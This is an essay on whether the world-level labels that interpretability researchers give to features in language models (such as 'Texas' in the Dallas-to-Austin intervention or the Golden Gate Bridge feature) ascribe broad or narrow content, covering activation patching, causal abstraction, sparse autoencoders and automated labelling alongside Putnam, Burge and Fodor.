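# Internal Interventions and World-Level Feature Labels in Mechanistic Interpretability

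## The question, and what broad and narrow content mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and processes behind its outputs. Once researchers find a part, they test it by changing its state and observing the output. They also name it, usually after something outside the network, such as a bridge or a dog's head.

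*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed a group of internal features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on a group labelled "California", the output changed to "Sacramento". The researchers changed only numbers inside the network, but the labels they had given those numbers refer to places in the outside world.

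Philosophers of mind were arguing over whether this gap matters for people long before language models existed. If what the label "Texas" ascribes to the network depends partly on the network's surroundings, then inspecting the network alone could never fully check the label, and an explanation that relies on the label also relies on facts outside the network. If it doesn't depend on the surroundings at all, the label must mean something more modest than it appears to.

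### Tokens, activations, features and labels

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. It computes each new token through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the *activation* at that layer and position.

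The separate numbers seldom make sense on their own. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a single neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions, and researchers think this is partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in a network's activations that they treat as single meaningful components. A feature can be strongly active on one input and inactive on the next. To find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team trained a separate set of 30 million units to stand in for part of the original network.

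A *label* is the short verbal description that researchers attach to a feature after reading passages of text on which it is active and trying to say what the passages share. In the Dallas example, "Texas" labels a group of features that the team put together by hand because their meanings seemed related and they played similar roles. Because the team settled the labels and groupings separately, before measuring what the interventions did, we can ask whether the labels fit the results.

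### Vehicles and contents

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two ways, and the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of both in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In a 2020 article on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues describe features as things inside the network that are connected by weights. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features", meaning parts of dogs. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

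Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the Dallas example, the vehicle is a group of features and the content, if the label is right, is Texas. A feature, as defined above, is always a vehicle or part of one, so Texas itself is not a feature.

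Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the distinction to separate two lines of research. One concerns vehicles, such as whether a network carries a given content in a single neuron or in a direction spread over many. The other concerns contents, such as whether a language model represents facts about real things or only the grammar and statistics of words. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. An experimenter might know exactly which numbers to suppress to stop the model from outputting "Austin" and still not know whether those numbers represent the state of Texas, the word "Texas", or something vaguer, like the region around Dallas.

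Vehicles and content also play different roles in an explanation. Vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output. Content, which is not itself a link in that causal chain, explains on Williams and colleagues' account why the chain amounts to answering a question about a state capital.

What gives a vehicle its content is an open question. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and they list as candidates the state's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples, or other vehicles. If training history helps determine content, two networks could be identical today and still represent different things, which would be impossible if only the relations among vehicles inside the network counted. Philosophers argued about that difference through two thought experiments in particular.

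### Twin Earth and the arthritis case

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is XYZ, his abbreviation for a chemical make-up other than H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets the scene in about 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. Oscar, a competent speaker of English, lives on Earth. His exact duplicate on Twin Earth is disposed to say all the same sentences, including "Water is wet".

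Putnam claims that the two men's words refer to different substances. Oscar's "water" refers to H2O, because that is the liquid he and his neighbours have dealt with all their lives. Twin Oscar has never seen H2O or heard of anyone who had, so his "water" can hardly refer to it; it refers to XYZ. Since the men are the same on the inside, what is inside them does not settle what their words refer to. If the meaning of a word is supposed to settle its reference, then, as Putnam put it, meanings "ain't in the head". Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life but is not about water.

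Twin Oscar cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar, because human bodies are mostly water. This is a small flaw in the story, and Putnam gave other examples that avoid it, such as a switch of aluminium and molybdenum. The problem does not arise for neural networks, because anyone with a network's weights file can make an exact duplicate and run it somewhere else.

Burge's own case, from his 1979 paper "Individualism and the Mental", depends on the speaker's community, whereas Putnam's depends on chemistry. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis but also believes he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him he is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Suppose instead that the man's body and history are exactly the same, but his community uses "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. He says the same words to his doctor, but Burge argues that he now has a different belief,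 which may well be true. People generally intend their words to be judged by what better-informed people would say, so those people help determine what others think. Burge held that the argument works for nearly any sort of word, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes a list of his that runs from artifact terms to action verbs. His social version bears more directly than Putnam's on a label like "Texas", because law and convention, not chemistry, determine where a US state begins and ends.

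*Broad content* is content that can differ between two internally identical systems because their surroundings or histories differ. *Narrow content* is content that internally identical systems must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares narrow content to the shape of a penny, which any exact duplicate of the penny would share. Whether the penny is in someone's pocket, by contrast, depends on where it happens to be. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests the description "the clear liquid around here" as a stand-in for the narrow content of "water". Both Oscars could accept that description, though it refers to a different liquid for each of them.

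Some philosophers dispute the verdicts that these definitions rely on. Gabriel Segal points to concepts such as *witch* and *phlogiston*, which are meant to pick out real kinds but don't. People reasoned with these concepts and acted on them, so the concepts must have had content that did not come from a real kind. Segal suspects that the same is true of concepts whose kinds do exist. He and others, including Kent Bach and Tim Crane, also doubt that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. They argue that someone who would draw such odd inferences about the disease has a concept of his own, which is the same in both communities. Experimental philosophers have also put cases of this kind to ordinary people, found that their intuitions differed, and concluded that intuitions about cases do not settle which theory of reference is correct.

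In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, *extreme externalists* think that all or nearly all content is broad, and *extreme internalists* think the examples fail to show that any content is broad. A compromise between them holds that ordinary content is often broad but that many beliefs also have a narrow content.

### Two questions that often run together

Whether content depends on surroundings is a separate question from whether an explanation of behaviour has to classify states by such content. *Individualism* is the view that explanations of behaviour should classify a system's states only by what is internal to it. *Anti-individualism* is the view that they may, or must, classify states partly by their relations to the surroundings. Burge, however, uses "anti-individualism" for his view about content, which is one reason people confuse the two questions.

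Jerry Fodor argued in 1987, roughly, that mental states can have broad content but that this content doesn't explain behaviour. He reasoned that mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content, and that what a thing can cause depends only on its intrinsic properties. Broad content depends on more than those properties, since intrinsic duplicates can differ in it. He concluded that the content that explains behaviour must be narrow, even if the content we ordinarily attribute to people's mental states is broad.

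The argument depends mostly on the claim about causes, which has two supports. First, causation is local, so the surroundings can affect what a person does only by first changing something in the person. Second, a fair comparison of causal powers holds the setting fixed. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift the same mass on Earth. Similarly, Oscar can get water from a tap and his twin cannot, but they could do the same things if they were in the same place.

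Burge accepts that causation is local but denies that classification must therefore be local too. He points out that scientists usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. A heart and a similar organ whose function is to pump waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor later weakened his claim about causes. He accepted that some of a body's relations to other things affect what it can do, such as those that make it a planet, but that others do not, such as being in a universe where a particular coin landed heads. The disagreement is then about which outside relations matter to causal powers, and that is much harder to settle in general terms.

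Putnam, who invented Twin Earth, was more relaxed than either man about marking the difference between water and XYZ. His *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* considers how to translate a Twin Earth speaker who says there is a glass of water on the table. Putnam would write "water" and sometimes add a footnote about XYZ, depending on why he was translating. But he thought a dictionary-maker should count the difference in what the words refer to as a difference in meaning.

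### The combination claim

Interpretability gives this old dispute an odd new case, because its tests look like Fodor's picture and its labels look like Burge's. The *combination claim* is that interpretability tests states as an individualist would and names them as an anti-individualist would. It rests on four premises:

1. The tests act only on states inside the network.
2. Researchers take labels from what a feature's activating examples share, and they describe it in worldly terms.
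3. Labels of this kind ascribe broad content.
4. The labels do explanatory work, so that an explanation without them would be a poorer one.

No author seems to have made the claim in this exact form. It combines points from related discussions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that a label based only on correlation may be imposed by the investigator, and looks to intervention for a stronger basis. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) lists the dependence of content on surroundings as one obstacle to inferring a system's goals from its internal states. Chalmers raises the same difficulty for interpretability in general.

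An individualist can resist this argument in two ways. The simpler is to reject premise 4 and treat the label "Texas" as a *gloss*, an informal description that helps people follow an explanation without being part of it. The explanation of "Austin" would then consist only of vehicles and their effects on one another. The other way is to keep the labels in the explanation but reject premise 3. "Texas" would then ascribe a narrow content, which any exact duplicate of the network would share wherever it ran.

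The anti-individualist objects to premise 1, or to how people interpret it. Everyone agrees that suppressing a feature changes only numbers in the network. But premise 1 supports the combination claim only if it also means that the tests identify and classify states by their internal properties alone, and the anti-individualist denies this. The experimenters chose which numbers to suppress because those numbers were active on text about Texas, and they counted "Sacramento" as the fitting result because Sacramento is the capital of California. On this reading, the tests relied on facts about the outside world from the start, and the explanation is entirely anti-individualist.

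Premise 2 describes practice more than it states a philosophical thesis, and none of the readings depends on rejecting it. It does have exceptions. For example, Lindsey and colleagues also have a group called "say a capital", which is named for what the model is about to output.

The mixed reading accepts all four premises, with premise 1 taken in its strong sense. Burge's organ example suggests that this mixture need not be a fault, since a surgeon can clamp an organ to see what it does and still call it a heart because of its role in a normal body. But clamping would also stop the flow in the waste pump, so the surgeon cannot use it to tell which of the two organs it is. Likewise, an exact duplicate of Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the same input and intervention, would also answer "Sacramento", whatever surroundings it ran in. Anyone who accepts the four premises therefore needs evidence other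 than the intervention for the part of the label that depends on things outside the network.

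## What patching and ablation test

To judge premise 1 of the combination claim, in both its plain and strong senses, we need to look at what experimenters choose, change and measure.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. For the Dallas example, the *clean* prompt is the original one, and the *contrast* prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The experimenter then runs the network three times:

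1. In the clean run, the network processes the Dallas prompt and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the contrast run, the network processes the Oakland prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the Oakland prompt again, but at one layer and position the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute with the new numbers.

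If the output moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin", the copied activation carried something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use. Experimenters usually repeat the patch at many layers and positions to find where this happens.

They also need a measure of how far the output moved. A network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure the difference between the logits of two answers. This cancels the effect of anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that promotes city names in general.

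Suppose the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the contrast run and +2 in the patched run. The patch recovers 4 of the 5 points between the contrast run and the clean run, so the recovered share is (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8.

That figure depends on the choice of score. If the two cities were the only possible outputs, the same logits would give "Austin" a probability of about 95% in the clean run, 12% in the contrast run and 88% in the patched run, and the recovered share would be about 0.91. If the experimenter only checked which city ranked higher, the recovery would be complete. The logit difference can also rise when a patch damages the network. In the invented example, a patch that carried no information about Texas but left the network with no preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0, and so appear to recover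 0.4 of the behaviour.

### What a success or a failure can show

The patch above tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the clean behaviour on the contrast prompt. Copying an Oakland activation into the Dallas run tests whether the Dallas activation it replaces is *necessary* to keep that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give very different results.

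They imagine a circuit in which component C works only if A and B are both clean. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but spoiling A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead works whenever either A or B is clean, restoring A is enough, and spoiling A alone does nothing because B is still clean. A null result is therefore hard to interpret. In the circuit that needs both components, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A carries some of the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026) states, in its explanation of the method for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, which is not true of this circuit.

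A successful patch can also mislead. A component late in the network receives the results of earlier steps, so restoring it can bring back "Austin" even if it only promotes that word. The patch would score highly, but we would learn little about Texas from it.

*Ablation* tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution and checking what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input. If that input is a matched contrast prompt, this is the same as copying the Oakland activation into the Dallas run.

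When the output breaks, the cause is clearer with some of the three methods than with others. Zeroing an activation removes all the information it carries, which might include that the text is in English as well as which city it mentions. It can also put later layers into states that no ordinary input produces, so the output may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's usual function. Resampling from a matched prompt avoids much of this because it keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

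Some networks also have backup components. One much-studied task is to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers ablated an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) that was important for this task, another head became active and compensated for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have badly underestimated the original head's contribution.

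### The Texas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or had just memorised the completion. They began with an *attribution graph*, a diagram whose nodes include the active features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers other features and the output. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features raised "Texas" features, which raised "say Austin" features with help from features for "capital" and "say a capital". The graph also showed a shortcut, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

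The team then suppressed each group of features in turn by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values, a stronger intervention than zero ablation. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model output something that wasn't a capital.

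The researchers found the "California" features for the swap that produced "Sacramento" by making a second graph from the Oakland prompt and looking for the features that took the place of "Texas". They also swapped in some places that are not US states, and those swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the output.

These results are good evidence that the model has an intermediate step between the city and the capital, and that it handles the request for a capital separately. One kind of intervention changed which capital the model named, and another changed whether it named a capital at all. But this example is one of the method's successes, and the team reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

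The features also belong to the separately trained substitute, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how closely such substitutes match the original. Their largest substitute for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the substitute's output match exactly, but two systems can give the same output by different mechanisms. When they disturbed both systems in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

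Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the Dallas test reduces this problem without removing it. The manipulated features came from the substitute, but the original model produced "Sacramento". If the substitute had badly misdescribed the computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues describe also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, fixed at their undisturbed values. The experiments therefore leave out any effect that a swap would have had by changing those patterns.

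Šekrst and Geld also think the swap lets us check whether the intermediate state really represents Texas. That seems too strong. The swap could have refuted the claim that these features help lead the model to the capital of Texas, but it could have produced "Sacramento" even if the features represented only the word "Texas".

### Where the world comes in

Patching and ablation operate entirely inside the network while it runs. The experimenter connects them to the outside world by choosing the prompts before the run and describing the output after it.

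Heimersheim and Nanda show that which parts of a model patching finds depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If we patch in activations from an Italian version of the sentence, we find the parts that handle the language. If we patch from "The Louvre is in", we find the parts that handle the landmark. If we use one prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and another that asks for its country, we find the parts that select which fact about it to recall. The network is the same in all three cases, but the difference between the prompts changes, and we know what that difference is because we understand the sentences.

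A successful patch shows that an activation carries information about the difference between two prompts. But "Dallas" and "Oakland" are different tokens, name cities in different states, and appear in different kinds of text. The experimenter copies the same numbers whichever difference we mention, so we have already chosen one of these differences when we describe the patch as a test for the *state*.

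Similar choices come up with the output, which is a score for every token. Lindsey and colleagues call the effects of their suppressions "semantically reasonable", partly because the outputs after suppressing "Dallas" were state capitals. But Sacramento is a state capital because of a law, not because of anything about the token "Sacramento". The +3 in the invented example can also be described in two ways. It is the logit of one token minus the logit of another, which depends only on the network and its input. Describing it as the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one also depends on which city is the capital of Texas. If Texas had moved its capital to Houston after the network was trained, the clean run would still give +3, but the experimenter would have to record a mistake by the network.

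An individualist can reply that all this concerns how people design and describe experiments. A technician who knows no English would measure the same 0.8 if given two sequences of token IDs, a layer, a position and the IDs of two output tokens. Knowledge of geography helped someone choose the sequences, but it isn't part of the measurement.

This reply seems right about any single patch, but it is less convincing about a series of patches. Suppose that patches on dozens of cities all give the expected results. These results support the conclusion that the model goes from city to state to capital only if someone sorts the prompts by state and the outputs by capital. The technician could sort them another way, such as by which tokens tend to occur together in text, and might get the same groups. But if a city's name appears mostly in text about a neighbouring state, the two ways of sorting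 would give different predictions for that city's output, and an experimenter could check which was right.

The role of meaning therefore qualifies premise 1 without refuting it. Researchers change something inside the network and record the token scores it computes, but they use facts about the world to choose their contrasts and sort their results. An individualist defending the strong premise would have to show that an internal or purely textual way of sorting works as well, and an anti-individualist rejecting the premise would have to show that such sorting works worse.

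### Matching a network to an algorithm

In a more formal approach called *causal abstraction*, the experimenter writes down the expected pattern of results in advance. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave general definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed them into a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version researchers typically use.

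The experimenter first proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm might look up the city's state, store it in a variable S, and output the capital of S. The experimenter then matches S to part of the network's activations and tests the match with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches whose effect the algorithm predicts. If the experimenter sets S to its value for Oakland while the input is still Dallas, the algorithm outputs "Sacramento". The experimenter then overwrites the matched part of the activations in the network's Dallas run with its value from the Oakland run, and checks whether the network also outputs "Sacramento". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials, on inputs held back for testing, in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

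Since networks often spread information over many neurons, S may not correspond to any particular set of them. The experimenter therefore applies a reversible function φ to the activation h, swaps some of the numbers in φ(h), and applies the inverse of φ to return to the network's own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which trains φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Most work requires φ to be linear, which in practice means roughly a rotation of the activation space.

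Even a perfect match would leave open what S refers to. If a second experimenter renamed the values of S, so that "Texas" became 1 and "California" became 2, every intervention would have the same result and the accuracy would not change. The match supports a structural claim, that something in the network depends on the city and determines the capital. An individualist can accept that claim, but the name "Texas" then needs a basis other than the match.

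The claim about structure is also uncertain. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm. They cite a result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so more than one algorithm can fit the same network.

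### Patches that open an unused path

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2024) that patching a single direction can create an illusion.

Suppose the activation at some point in the network consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for Dallas and −1 for Oakland, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the output towards "Austin" if it were positive, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. This activation therefore doesn't contribute to the difference in output between the two cities, and copying the whole Dallas activation, (1, 0), over the Oakland activation, (−1, 0), doesn't change the output.

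Suppose we patch only along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. The two activations differ along this direction because their first numbers differ. Giving the Oakland activation the Dallas value along the diagonal adds 1 to both of its numbers, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now positive, and the output moves towards "Austin". The patch has opened a path that the network never uses, so its effect could mislead us into concluding that the diagonal direction carries the identity of the state.

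Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year. (Geiger co-authored both papers.) They argued that the original paper defines an illusion too broadly, because its definition covers explanations we would intuitively want to accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The reply has some merit, because a direction that a network uses may well include a part that later layers ignore. But the invented case shows that a successful patch along one direction is not enough evidence by itself. Researchers would do well to check also whether patching the whole activation has an effect, and whether the patched state resembles any that occurs on ordinary inputs. The second check also applies to the Texas experiment, because a feature pushed to a negative multiple of its value is in a state it would not normally reach.

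### Maps that can match anything

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general problem. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if φ can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. They assume that there are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text. They also assume that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output can be produced by some activation. The network must also be large enough, and suitably ordered, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it.

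The proof works because a flexible enough φ can act as a lookup table if every input produces distinct activations. It can send each combination of swapped numbers to an activation that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires, so the match comes from φ and not from anything the network has learned.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models on the task with two names, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with a non-linear φ, they could match an algorithm for the task to models of all sizes. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task.

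Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the trivial result. Linear maps also followed the models' actual performance more closely, and came near a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But the restriction is justified only if networks really encode information linearly, which the interventions themselves assume. The restriction may miss information that has a non-linear form, but without it we have no principled way to decide how complex φ may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They find the linear results intuitively more believable, but admit they can't justify this formally.

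The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how common non-linear encodings are. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers have found them in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That gives some support to the linear restriction for now, although researchers who mostly use linear methods are less likely to find one.

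The dilemma has little to do with the world outside the network. A restriction on φ is an assumption about vehicles, and an individualist can make it as easily as anyone else. But one way of telling good matches from bad ones depends on what the inputs mean. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the accuracy was low, which suggests that φ had memorised its training examples and had not found a variable that the network uses. Running such a check requires deciding which new inputs the match ought to cover, and here that meant knowing that the new words were also people's names.

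The Texas experiment avoids the worst of this problem because the team trained the substitute's units to reproduce the model's internal computations, not to make the swap succeed. But the researchers themselves decided which features belonged together and what to call them.

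## How a feature gets its name, and what the name claims

Most features are found and named in two stages. An auxiliary network first finds the features without using any descriptions. A person or a language model then uses the examples that activate each feature to give it a world-level label, as premise 2 describes.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million.

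The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature, replacing any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to get a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, then

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

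loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Three units of (1, 0) and four units of (0, 1) reconstruct the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of (0.6, 0.8) also reconstruct it exactly, but with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the solution that uses one feature. In the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

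The loss does not reward readability. Šekrst and Geld point out that a dictionary of unreadable directions would have an equally low loss if it reconstructed the activations as accurately from as few features. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they call the loss only a proxy for what they wanted.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) warns against assuming that the parts of a good reconstruction must be units of meaning. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would turn up in many words, and we could rebuild the words from the columns, but no column would be part of what a word means.

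The penalty can also produce features that are awkward to name. In Grindrod's example, an autoencoder could learn one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both would be active on "Lily", so it incurs a smaller penalty if the first feature covers only women's names other than "Lily". The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. We should therefore be careful with the word "the" in "the Texas feature", because a different dictionary for the same network might contain several such features or none.

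The substitute network in the Texas experiment closely resembles a sparse autoencoder, and training similarly pushes it to keep few features active. The main difference is that an autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input.

### From activating examples to a scored label

People originally labelled neurons by looking through their activating examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, in three steps:

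1. They collected passages of text on which a neuron was active.
2. They showed these passages to GPT-4 and asked for a short description of what made the neuron active.
3. They gave GPT-4 the description and some text, and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the labels, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

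The team labelled all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. The scores improved when the team asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its label based on how the neuron responded to them. Scores were low partly because single neurons mixed unrelated functions. When Templeton and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 100 random features and 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, the features scored significantly better on average.

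A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 uses of "stop" and the feature is active on 100 of them, 60 after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all 100 active cases, so its recall is 100%, but it also covers the 900 inactive ones, so its precision is 10%. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 100% but a recall of 60%. EleutherAI argues that the correlation score of Bills and colleagues favours recall, and so gives broad labels scores that are too high. This would happen, for example, if most test passages came from text on which the feature is active, because they would contain few other uses of "stop".

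Bills and colleagues also tried scoring labels by intervention. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they replaced the neuron's real activations with those GPT-4 predicted from the label, and measured how much the model's output changed. This test is stricter because it gives more weight to errors that affect the output. But it still tests only whether the label describes *when* the neuron is active, so a label could pass without describing what the neuron does to the output.

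Later methods have mostly changed who does the judging. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus read passages on which a feature was active and rate the label from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision conference paper, uses paid human raters instead. With three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per label, it reports an expected error of roughly 20% to 25% in the measured correlation. That is a large error for a procedure that people would have to repeat for millions of features. Natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld examine, use a language model to describe each activation directly, without a dictionary.

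A good score doesn't show which of several correlated properties the feature responds to. In ordinary text, passages about Texas usually contain the word "Texas", so the labels "the state of Texas" and "the word 'Texas'" would lead to similar predictions and scores. Šekrst and Geld make this point generally, adding that a label that captures only a correlate may fail when the data change. The label and its score also depend on the dataset the passages come from, and the procedure produces labels even for untrained networks.

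Reading more examples sometimes reveals a mistake in a label. Grindrod examined a feature whose automatic label described words for physical actions involving force or effort. Its strongest examples were phrases like "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so he suggests that the feature responds to verbs applied to parts of the body. He also notes that some automatic labels are based on the tokens a feature makes more or less likely, as well as on its activating examples. Those labels are a partial exception to premise 2.

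### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known label of this kind belongs to feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. They say the feature responds to descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for consistency with the label. It rated all the strong ones highly consistent, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

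These tests began with passages on which the feature was active, so they measured precision. Recall was harder to measure, because the researchers had no unbiased way of generating text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every case the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature, which is good evidence that it does not depend on the English name.

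The main objection to the label concerns weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the largest activations most influence the model's behaviour, and that very weak ones probably mean little. Both points can be true, because the label describes the feature well at high strength even though it poorly describes the full range of text that activates it.

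This feature was one of the five that the team found most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Of the other four, one responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases involving "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A researcher who saw only this phrase could not have told the five features apart.

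The team then tested the feature's influence on the output by clamping it, which means holding it at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they clamped it at ten times the highest value they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

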